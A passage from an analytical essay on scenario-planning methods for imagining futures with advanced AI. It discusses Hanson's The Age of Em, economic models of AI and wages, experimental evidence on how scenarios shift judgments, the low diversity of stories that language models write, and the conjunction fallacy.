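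The team therefore asked scientists to look for technical errors, suggest alternatives and list the research each product would need. Listing the research helped move the discussion beyond whether the products were possible. Colleagues also searched 4,700 publications for related work.

These checks covered the technology but not its social effects, so the descriptions could in principle have depicted a very unfamiliar society. But the team wrote them in the style of technical sales literature, and Selin acknowledges that presenting the future as products imposes a framework of capitalism and markets. The description of a prison without bars also keeps imprisonment as an institution.

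Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, apply a similar standard to scenarios in general, saying there should be enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". On AI, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. Officials would struggle to justify spending on a scenario without some test of this kind.

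Sardar and Sweeney worried that demanding plausibility keeps scenarios close to what people already accept. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Participants considered either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market, and gave extreme low and high values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. The researchers asked one group for values that were extreme but still "probable", another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar answers, and the third gave more extreme ones.

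This is good evidence that the word "plausible" stretches people's thinking less than scenario planners hope, and that changing one word can help. But the researchers chose what participants would estimate, so a more extreme answer, such as twice as many deaths, describes a worse epidemic rather than a different kind of society. The experiment also doesn't show whether the more extreme values were better forecasts.

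Part of the dispute comes from the word "plausibility". Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no agreement on its meaning, and distinguishes using it to limit scenarios from using it to help people explore the future. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the usual choice between plausibility and probability and recommend combining them in more ways.

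A group can avoid much of the problem by writing the strange scenario first and only then asking what would have to be true for it to happen, as the nanotechnology team asked its scientists. For the voting AI, the group would need a way to prove that all 50 million copies are identical and a reason for politicians to give up campaigning. If the group can't find a believable reason, it should not plan around the scenario, but it may still have learned something about what elections are for.

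### Borrowed strangeness

People who are told to be strange may reach for science fiction. Westfahl (2009), a critic of the genre, writes that reading or writing it doesn't give anyone a special ability to foresee the future. Avin lists several reasons why stories about AI can mislead: writers have to entertain, some perspectives get little attention, audiences and critics rarely judge a story by how well it prepares anyone for the future, and a robot is easier to show than software spread across a network. A film of the second weirdtopia would probably give each voting AI a face, and viewers would wonder whether the robots were loyal. They might overlook the person who installs the updates, who could change 50 million votes.

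Several readers who answered Yudkowsky turned to existing fiction, including Borges's story of a society ruled by lottery. One pointed out that Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem* already contained something like the secret science in Yudkowsky's own example. A facilitator could routinely ask whether anyone knows a film or novel with the same premise as the group's scenario. If someone does, the group can keep the idea but should work out what the story left out, such as who grows the food. A group can also build a strange world from a wild card, or from established theory, as in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, and then it has less need to borrow a plot.

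## Extrapolating from social science, as in The Age of Em

Established theory can supply many of the institutions that a group writing a weirdtopia would otherwise have to invent one by one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes a single technical change, that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He then asks what physics, computer science, economics and sociology imply about the rest of the world. Hanson calls such a model an *em*, short for emulation. An em thinks and remembers as the scanned person did, but anyone with the file and spare hardware can copy it, or run it faster or slower than a human brain.

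Hanson proceeds roughly as follows.

1. He fixes the assumptions. Ems are cheap, nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks, and other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability.
2. He takes one area of life at a time, such as wages, cities or marriage, and looks up what researchers already know about it.
3. He asks what those findings imply when most workers are ems.
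4. When several answers seem about equally likely, he tends to choose the one that is simplest to analyse.
5. He combines the answers into a single scenario whose parts do not contradict one another.

Hanson sets aside hopes and fears and asks what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. His colleague Bryan Caplan, who became one of the book's sternest critics, described it on Econlib as "hard social science fiction". Anything strange in the scenario is supposed to come from social science theories, so a critic can dispute the scenario one step at a time.

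### Why copied workers would earn so little

Suppose the hardware and power for one em cost $2 an hour, and accountants earn $40 an hour. An em accountant who makes a copy of herself adds a worker who earns $38 an hour more than she costs to run. Her rivals can do the same, and as the number of accountants grows, their pay falls. Suppose employers would hire 1 million accountants at $40 an hour, 10 million at $10 and 50 million at $2. With 10 million accountants, each new copy still earns $8 an hour more than it costs, so the copying continues. It stops at 50 million, when the wage reaches $2. If pay fell any lower, some copies could not pay for their hardware and power and would stop running.

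Hanson expects most of today's extra pay for cleverness or training to disappear, because the cost of training one em can be spread over all its copies. If it costs $1 million to train an em as an accountant, and there are 10 million copies, the training costs ten cents per copy. Employers would also hire more lawyers for every janitor than they do now, because lawyers would no longer be much more expensive.

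The argument depends on three conditions, the first of which is free entry: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves and compete. Copies of a single willing accountant could fill all 50 million jobs, but as a monopolist she could set her own wage. Hanson expects wages to fall close to costs by the time 1,000 people have become ems and compete for jobs.

There must also be no cartel, but if all the accountants agreed to charge $20, any of them could win more work by charging $19. Finally, there must be no law that effectively limits copying. A cap of 1 million accountants would keep their pay at $40, but a country without a cap could sell accountancy for $2. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicts that anything short of harsh worldwide enforcement would create a huge black market. His prediction is a guess about politics and is much less certain than the arithmetic.

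Human accountants would have to match the price. At $2 an hour, they would earn $16 for an eight-hour day, which would not cover food and rent in most rich countries. Hanson expects humans to live off investments in the em economy instead, and advises readers to hold wealth that does not depend on wages.

The example so far leaves out sleep. An em who works 12 hours a day and rests for the other 12 must earn $4 for each hour of work to pay for running all 24 hours. Hanson expects employers to avoid this cost with *spurs*, copies that start the day rested and end or retire when the work is done. He estimates that spurs cost a third to a half as much.

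It is also unclear how poor the ems would be. *Book review* (2016), on the Bayesian Investor blog, asks whether "near subsistence" means 1% above subsistence or 50% above it. Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, so wages in this example could be as high as $8 an hour. An em who works 12 hours a day and pays $48 a day to keep running would earn $96 at that wage and have half of it left to spend, but would have nothing left at $4 an hour.

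### An economy that doubles every month

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, so after a year it is 4,096 times as large. Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years, which is growth of less than 5% a year.

*Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short paper by Hanson, explains why ems would speed up economic growth. Factories can now build machines quickly, but not the skilled people to run them. In a standard textbook formula, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. A factory that makes hardware for ems would in effect be making workers, so machines and workers could both increase quickly.

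Hanson supports the monthly figure in two ways. First, today's factories take about one to three months to produce machinery comparable to their own. Second, he extrapolates from past growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. Both the book and the IEEE Spectrum article estimate that after another such jump, the economy would double every week to month.

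The division gives a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). A doubling time of one week would require growth to speed up 780-fold, far more than in either earlier jump. One month is within the corrected range, but the range is based on only two jumps, and nobody measured growth before the first.

In his main critique for Econlib (2016), Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that planning rules, scarce materials and any task that ems do badly would all slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth that followed farming and industry. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles,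 and that Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

Caplan has a good point about factories, because the time a factory takes to reproduce its machinery doesn't include the time needed to open a mine or get a permit. But the argument about wages can hold even if growth is much slower. Going from 1 million accountants to 50 million takes between five and six doublings, which is less than six months if the em population doubles monthly and nearly six years if it doubles annually. Slower growth would give governments more time to pass the laws that Hanson assumes they won't enforce.

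### Huge cities and the speed of light

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few enormous cities. He bases this on urban economics, which treats a city's size as a balance between the benefits and costs of crowding. According to *Brain emulation economies*, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10% and traffic congestion costs per person by 34%. If a city grew from 10 million people to 1 billion at these rates, output per person would nearly double while congestion costs per person rose sevenfold. Ems can meet in virtual reality without travelling, so they would get most of the benefit with little of the congestion. But nobody has studied a city of a billion, and the 10% gain may not continue that far.

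Physics limits how fast the ems in these cities can usefully think, because paying for more computing power does not make signals travel faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. The cost of running an em is therefore roughly proportional to its speed, unless it runs so slowly that memory becomes the main cost.

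Hanson assumes that a virtual meeting feels natural if the delay is shorter than the participants' reaction time, which for humans is at least a tenth of a second. For an em that runs 1,000 times as fast, the reaction time is a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time, light can travel to a point 15 kilometres away and back, which is the limit Hanson gives. An em running ten times faster than that could meet naturally only with those within 1.5 kilometres. Hanson therefore expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, fast enough to be productive but slow enough to meet others across a city. This conclusion is more secure than the one about city size because the speed of light will not change, although engineers might change an em's reflexes.

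### Do findings about humans apply to ems?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander admired the book but doubted that ems would stay human enough for its analysis to apply. In *Book Review* (2016), he expects employers to suppress ems' sexual desire, give them the equivalent of stimulant drugs and perhaps control the parts of their minds that feel reward. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits are useful at work, because breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people maintain relationships. This evidence comes from unmodified people, so it cannot show how productive a modified em would be.

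Caplan thinks employers would copy the most docile people and enslave the copies. Hanson answers that slavery has been rare and that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so employers would have to find volunteers or kill people. Caplan cites as a counterexample the Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly produced a bomb.

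Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports that Caplan judged them 80% wrong. From the details Caplan gave, Hanson counted only 63% as judged wrong, and he traced half of those judgments to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. On Econlib, Caplan placed the book around the 20th percentile for accuracy by academic standards, but at the 99th or higher for its number of forecasts. Both men were judging whether the book's conclusions followed from its assumptions, and nobody can yet check those conclusions against events because there are no ems.

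The audit also shows that a scenario built from hundreds of conclusions is very unlikely to be right about all of them, even if each is likely on its own. The same is true of the chains on a futures wheel. A reader can still learn a lot from the conclusions that are right. But most of them may depend on ems having human personalities, and if ems don't, those conclusions may all be wrong.

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand", as quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. He expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. Sandberg warns that adding detail makes a scenario less likely but more convincing.

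### How the present gets back in

Hanson decides which theory applies to each question, and most theories describe institutions that already exist. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, points out that all our evidence about human societies comes from the past. Ems have firms, wages, courts, religions and marriages, and *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* (2020) complains that their society does not feel radically different from ours. Hanson says most readers instead found the book too weird.

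The Age of Em has workers who exist for an afternoon and clans of millions of copies of one person, but it usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The new institutions Hanson expects can reflect his own preferences. For decades he has promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and in the book ems use them to govern. Sandberg also suspects that specialists would dispute some of what Hanson presents as consensus.

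The Age of Em also carries over property law from the present. Humans stay rich in the book only if ems, who do all the work, leave them their wealth. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of taking it, and puts the chance at around 40% per human year. That would take about 100 generations a year, but ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through only about 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives 18%. Even that is a high risk over many years. Hanson says he offered "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth, not a guarantee.

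The book's assumption about AI has aged worst. Alexander objected in 2016 that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers and inferred from informal conversations that human-level AI was centuries away. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI trained on data now does work that Hanson expected to require copied brains. The book's conclusions based on sleep, ageing or marriage do not apply to such AI.

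The argument about copying does apply to AI, since a company can copy a trained AI system as easily as an em. Hanson had already applied it to "uploads or AIs" in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). An AI system may not receive a wage, but competition can still push the price of its work towards the cost of running it.

### Economic models of advanced AI

The effect of automation on human pay depends on which work remains. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article compares automation to a rising sea that covers the tasks machines can do. While the sea covers only the low ground, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, as mass-produced cars raised the pay of designers. If the sea then floods a wide plateau of tasks that machines had almost been able to do, people may keep only a few jobs, such as serving rich customers who want a person. Hanson thinks pay for those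 jobs could still rise. But if the sea covers every task, wages fall too low for most people to live on.

Wages also depend on physical equipment. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI workers may multiply much faster than railways and other equipment, so that each extra worker adds less to output. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work. If the number of workers, human and AI, rises 1,000-fold while equipment rises eightfold, then under the textbook formula used above, output rises 200-fold and the wage falls by 80%.

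In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a gentler result. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work given a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality, the arts or judging court cases, which need not. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does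 every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves because the computers are worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that most human work "won't be automated", a stronger claim than Restrepo's that much of it "may never be".

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns the value of the computing that he or she saves. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes three units and each unit produces $10 of output, the accountant earns $30 an hour, however many computers there are. But labour's share of income is H divided by Q + H. It is a half when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times as large.

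Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. He notes that this reasoning fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, for which the zone must compete with the AI economy. Restrepo and Epoch AI disagree in large part because only computing and human skill are scarce in his main case, while Epoch AI assumes that physical equipment is scarce too.

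| Model | Main assumption | Wages | Growth | Institutions taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Human minds can run on computers, and copies are cheap | Fall to near the cost of running a copy | The economy doubles about every month | Competitive markets, firms, property law |
| Epoch AI | AI workers multiply faster than equipment | May fall below subsistence | Each added worker contributes less | A labour market in which pay follows output |
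| Korinek and Suh | Machines master ever more complex tasks | Rise or collapse, depending on whether hard tasks run out | Faster if AI can do everything | Competitive markets, private investment |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and computing keeps growing | Settle at or below the cost of replacing the worker with computing | Matches the growth of computing, or exceeds it if AI also does science | Competitive markets, owners of computing |

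### What Restrepo's model does to the 2045 example

In the 2045 example, governments fund the citizens' income by taxing AI companies. Based on Restrepo's model, they may be taxing the wrong owners. Companies that sell similar AI in a competitive market can charge little more than their computing costs, so most of the money goes to whoever owns the chips, data centres and power supply. Suppose AI companies sell $5 trillion of work a year, as in the earlier backcast, but spend $4.8 trillion of it on computing. A 50% tax on the remaining profit would raise $100 billion, a tenth of what the citizens' income costs. A 21% tax on the income from computing would cover all of it. Restrepo also suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. If one AI company owned most of the computers or kept its rivals out, the tax on profits might work.

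The model also makes it hard to believe that daily life would stay much as it is now. If computing doubles every year, so does output, and after five years the same 21% tax would pay each adult $640,000 a year instead of $20,000. A group that keeps the income at $20,000 has to explain who gets the rest, or what stopped the growth.

How much people would still earn from work depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person, which nobody knows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If the world's capacity doubles every year from 2025 to 2045, and replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, the wages of 8 billion people could make up at most about 7% of world income on the low estimate for the brain. On the high estimate, the limit would be nearly 90%, because all the world's computers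 would match only about a billion people.

Money, states and human lifespans stay as they were, because Restrepo's model doesn't cover them. The model doesn't affect human voters either, unless the group also gives AI systems the vote. Hanson concluded that giving each em one vote works badly, presumably because a clan could win an election by copying itself. Weighting votes by speed might work, but the authorities would have to monitor closely how fast each em was running.

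## Whether the methods change what people imagine and decide

Each method changes the 2045 example in a different way, but anyone who knows what a method is for can write an example that shows the intended effect. Finding out whether the methods have these effects when other people use them requires comparisons and experiments. Most of the experiments measure what people judge or choose, and few examine what their scenarios contain.

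### One question, four methods

In 2009 the futurists Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz published a direct comparison of four methods. With some volunteers, they applied each method to the same interviews and list of driving forces, taken from a finished project on the future of civil society. FoAM's *Scenario Methods*, a collection of scenario techniques, quotes their findings at length.

| Method | How it builds scenarios | What Curry and Schultz found distinctive |
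|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two matrix | Crosses two uncertainties | Four scenarios that keep to alternative outcomes for one issue, at one scale |
| Causal layered analysis | Looks for the worldviews and metaphors under the issue | Conversations about the beliefs that shape how people see the issue and its possible outcomes |
| Manoa | Combines the knock-on effects of at least three emerging issues | Varied details at every level of a possible future |
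| Scenario archetypes | Fills in preset kinds of future | Outcomes across a guaranteed spread of worldviews |

Participants also had very different experiences with the four methods. Curry and Schultz concluded that none of them suits every purpose and recommended combining them.

This is useful advice for someone choosing a method, but weak evidence about what the methods do. The comparison covered one topic and a small group of practitioners, and nobody rated the scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. Some of the differences also follow from the instructions. Practitioners use the Manoa method for futures at least 25 years away and as unlike the present as possible, so surprising Manoa scenarios partly show that people followed the instructions. Two-by-two scenarios keep to one issue because the matrix varies only two things.

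FoAM reports that the most rewarding moment in its workshops comes when participants recognise the scenarios as caricatures of their present. This recognition may teach them a lot about their situation. But a caricature exaggerates what is already there, so it can leave every present-day institution in place.

### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in another

Spaniol and Rowland (2018) point out in *The Scenario Planning Paradox* that experiments on scenario planning are rare. They describe a field that keeps adding theories and classifications, and suggest that if its methods are in chaos, it needs much more empirical work to choose between them. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers'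 judgment. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that using scenarios made MBA students less sure of their forecasts. They gave wider ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as a profit margin or market share. For example, a student who had expected a market share between 18% and 22% might widen the range to between 12% and 27%.

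Schoemaker thinks this works by setting one bias against another. People tend to be overconfident, so their ranges are too narrow. They also often find a detailed story more likely than it is, and may even judge two events together more probable than one of them alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story about losing half the market makes that outcome feel possible, so people widen their range to include it. Sandberg worried that detail would make *The Age of Em* too convincing, but here the same effect helps counter overconfidence.

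For *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 people read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or none, then forecast something over the next fifty years, such as the murder rate in Chicago. People who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Those who had read two were no less confident than those who had read one.

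The conflict has at least three possible explanations. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that across several studies, confidence rose when researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when participants wrote their own. People may find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting, and that there was no control group, so being asked for a range a second time might have been enough to make them more cautious.

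The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek report a rise in confidence ratings. Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately, and it varied with the number and type of scenarios. Someone who has just read about Chicago in 2046 may feel better informed and still allow for a wide range of murder rates.

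### Writing a scenario without believing it

A method can change the content of a scenario without changing what its writer expects. In one experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues randomly assigned each of 81 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete a real assignment.

| Average per student | Realistic | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5.85 |
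| Finishing time if the scenario came true | 1.4 days early | 2.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Finishing time the student really expected | 1.1 days early | 1.5 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Plausibility of the scenario, by the student's own rating (0–10) | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

The worst cases contained about twelve times as many problems as the realistic accounts, but the students who wrote them expected to finish at about the same time as everyone else. They judged their own worst cases implausible and disregarded them. In a later experiment, making pessimistic scenarios more plausible did not lead people to use them when predicting their own completion times, but people did take such scenarios into account when predicting how long somebody else would take.

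Similarly, the minister who designed the citizens' income in the 2045 example might write a detailed account of its collapse and still expect it to work, while an official from another department might read the same account and begin to worry.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces a different bias, framing bias, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. People show framing bias when they choose differently because the same facts are worded differently, such as "a third of the staff will keep their jobs" and "two-thirds will lose them". Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves. Being less swayed by wording should help people compare AI policies, but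 it doesn't require imagining a society unlike today's.

### Transport planners and the next thirty years

Phadnis and colleagues took the research outside the classroom, running one-day workshops at three American transport organisations, which wanted advice on what to build for the next thirty years of freight. Participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners whom the organisers had chosen for their knowledge.

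1. Before seeing any scenario, each expert recommended for or against each investment and stated how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one of three or four ready-made scenarios. They did this at random, but gave each scenario a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners.
3. The experts read about their scenario, watched a video set in it, and discussed with their group what the region would need in that world.
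4. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts voted with poker chips and could change their votes after discussion.
5. They answered the original questions again.
6. After lunch, the groups presented their scenarios to one another and looked for investments that would be useful in most of them and wasteful in none. Then everyone answered the questions a third time.

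The table compares answers from before the workshop with answers from the end of the day. At the federal agency, the experts chose among four strategies instead of voting for or against particular investments.

| Host | What the experts judged | Pairs of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% changed; the share that were "highly certain" stayed at 46% |
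| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 70% changed; average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | The share choosing the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

At the port, average confidence barely moved because individual changes cancelled out. The number of judgments that experts held with 90–100% certainty fell from 63 to 52, and the number held with 60–70% certainty fell from 46 to 31, while the number at 80–90% rose from 45 to 71. At the state department, the number of judgments opposing investments rose from 69 to 94. Measuring only average confidence would have missed these changes.

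After the port's experts had worked with one scenario, 71% of their judgments had changed, and the scenario an expert worked with influenced the direction of the change. Across all investments, 47% of the changes were in favour of the investment and 53% were against it. The share in favour was 63% when an investment looked useful in the scenario, and the share against was 69% when it looked wasteful.

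The workshops had no control group, because the organisers needed advice from everyone they had invited. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed just as many minds. Experts were assigned to scenarios at random, which makes it less likely that the groups held different opinions from the start. But the researchers used the votes of these same experts to class each investment as useful or wasteful, so part of the result may only show that people answered consistently. The experts also talked to one another, and a persuasive colleague may have influenced them more than the scenario did.

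The move towards flexible strategies has a similar weakness. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. Support for the most flexible strategy rose from 7% to 11%, while support for a slightly less flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. The 351 pairs of answers came from 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than pairs from 351 people would be. The questionnaire also stated how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the preferred answer. Half the final choices were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because the experts thought American roads and railways would need repairs in any future.

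If scenarios do influence people in this way, reading only one is risky. An official who reads only the 2045 example may come to favour better tax software, while one who reads only about AI systems living as guests in towns may come to favour free electricity for them. Each would favour what suits the world they read about, without having learned how likely that world is. The afternoon session, in which experts compared investments across all the scenarios, was a sensible precaution.

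The workshops also suggest why familiarity bias may be hard to shift. At the state department, experts changed only 36% of the judgments they had been most certain of, but about 70% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since nobody can become more certain than "highly certain". But most people are more certain that money will still exist in thirty years than that a particular port needs another rail line. The workshops didn't test beliefs like the one about money, because every question was about roads, ports, railways and other things that transport agencies already pay for.

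### Scenarios written by machines

A language model can quickly write fifty scenarios, but they may not differ much. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had written for an online forum. Human judges and three automatic methods assessed how similar the stories were. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, and the most advanced models tended to converge on a generic narrative.

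Two common remedies made little difference: telling the model what to avoid, and raising its "temperature", a setting that makes its word choice more random. A randomly chosen word can change a character's name or the weather without changing the plot.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, also conclude that models cannot replace the variety that comes from different people. Neither paper is about foresight, and a prompt for a short story differs from a request for a society in 2045. But a lack of variety would be easy to miss in a workshop. Ten groups could each ask the same model for an unusual future and be pleased with the answer, and nobody would notice that the answers were nearly the same without reading all ten.

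How people use the models also matters. Zhou and colleagues listed some initial roles, such as developers, users and regulators, and had a language model play each in turn. The model named others who might affect a chatbot or be affected by it, until it found no new ones or reached a set limit. The researchers linked these characters in a network and favoured risks raised by those who connected otherwise separate groups. On a five-point scale, the resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, and 0.5 points higher than those from other teams of AI agents, without becoming less plausible. Giving a model specific roles may therefore widen its range of ideas more than telling it to be different. However, Govers and colleagues found no overall gain in novelty when an AI assistant helped human teams, so a model that lists more novel risks does not necessarily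 make the people using it more original.

Software can also search for varied futures without a language model. In *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), an analyst describes a situation and lists the events that could happen, including what each one requires and changes. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce, leaving out stories that break its rules for consistency, plausibility and relevance. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

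One test started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. They form 15 pairs, and if each pair is either at war or not, there are 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible combinations. With at most five events, the program could reach eight outcomes. Each of the three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years appeared at the end of a scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues built the program after those wars had started, so this result is less impressive than a forecast would have been.

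Software like this can search only among the events that someone has given it. It can keep people from overlooking combinations of those events, but it can't supply a change that nobody has thought of. In the 2045 example, five assumptions that can each hold or fail produce 32 combinations. If the analyst never thinks of an event that ends money, the program can find at most 16 of the 32, and money will survive in all of those.

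### A test for scenarios about advanced AI

No well-known experiment seems to have compared groups that wrote about advanced AI using one of these methods with similar groups that wrote without it. The study by Zhou and colleagues comes close, but all its teams drew a futures wheel. Of the 59 computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, 20 produced their scenarios in workshops, where researchers could have added a few groups that worked without the method.

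A fair test could use 108 groups of three people. Each group would have two hours and a facilitator, start from the sentence "In 2045, AI does nearly all office work", and write four 500-word scenarios.

1. **Assign groups at random.** A third discuss the question freely. Another third do the same, but also read one sentence telling them that their worlds need not resemble the present. The rest use a full method, such as Dator's four futures.
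2. **Ask about what the scenarios leave out.** A story that never mentions money may still take place in a world with money. After writing, each group therefore answers the same 20 questions about each of its worlds, such as whether people have employers, parliaments or pensions, and gives a reason wherever it has one.
3. **Hide the method from the coders.** Someone removes titles and telltale words such as "transformation". Two coders then mark each institution as changed, kept for a stated reason, or kept without one. In the study of students' assignments, a second coder agreed with the first on 88% of statements, which would be a good standard here.
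4. **Count the institutions kept without a reason.** This is the measure of familiarity bias.
5. **Measure variety separately.** Four scenarios form six pairs. For each pair, the coders work out the share of the 20 institutions on which the two worlds differ.

Some groups read one extra sentence because wording alone affected how much people borrowed from familiar fruit in the alien-fruit experiment. If that sentence works as well as Dator's four futures, a facilitator could use it instead and save an afternoon.

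Variety needs its own measure because a group could write four scenarios about ruined cities that contain few present-day institutions but hardly differ from one another. The coders should also compare scenarios from different groups, because a method might lead every group to the same four worlds, even if those four are very different from one another. This comparison would be especially important if the researchers added groups that worked with a language model.

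The number of groups comes from a standard rule of thumb. Suppose groups without a method keep 14 of the 20 institutions without giving a reason, the method lowers this to 12, and results typically vary by about 3 from group to group. Each condition then needs about 16 × (3 ÷ 2)², or 36, groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three conditions require 108 groups and 324 people, compared with 11 teams in the chatbot study.

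The same experiment could measure decisions. Each person would privately divide 100 points among ten AI policies, including some useful only if companies or money disappeared. They would do this before the session, after it, and again a month later, since Phadnis and colleagues did not find out how long the effects of their workshops lasted. Some groups may write very unfamiliar worlds and leave their points unchanged, as the students did with their worst cases. The researchers should then ask whether people dismissed those worlds as implausible or considered them and still preferred the same policies.

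## Whether the methods make forecasts more accurate

Imagining more varied futures might improve a group's forecasts, because the group considers outcomes it would otherwise have missed. It might also make them less accurate, because a well-described outcome tends to seem more likely. Psychologists have studied two errors that can have this effect.

### A detailed story that seems too likely

Schoemaker hoped to turn the *conjunction fallacy* to advantage, but it breaks a basic rule of probability. The probability of both A and B is

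P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term can't be more than 1, so each added detail either lowers a story's probability or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a group thinks there is a 20% chance that the citizens' income in the 2045 example will end by 2055. It then reads a story in which the largest AI company moves its data centres abroad in 2049, tax revenue halves and parliament abolishes the income. The group finds this convincing and gives it a 25% chance. But the income ends by 2055 whenever the story comes true, so the story can't be more likely than the income ending by then.

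Anyone who traded on both opinions would be certain to lose money. They would buy a ticket for $25 that paid them $100 if the story came true, and sell a ticket for $20 that required them to pay $100 if the income ended for any reason. If the income survived, or ended as in the story, they would lose $5. If it ended in some other way, they would lose $105.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) warn that policymakers are mistaken when they think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

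The contradiction shows that at least one of the group's figures is wrong, but not which one. The story may have impressed the group too much, or the group may not have considered that companies could leave until the story described it, in which case 20% was too low.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

People can make a related error without believing any single story too much. If they judge many vivid cases one at a time, they may give each a modest probability, but those probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

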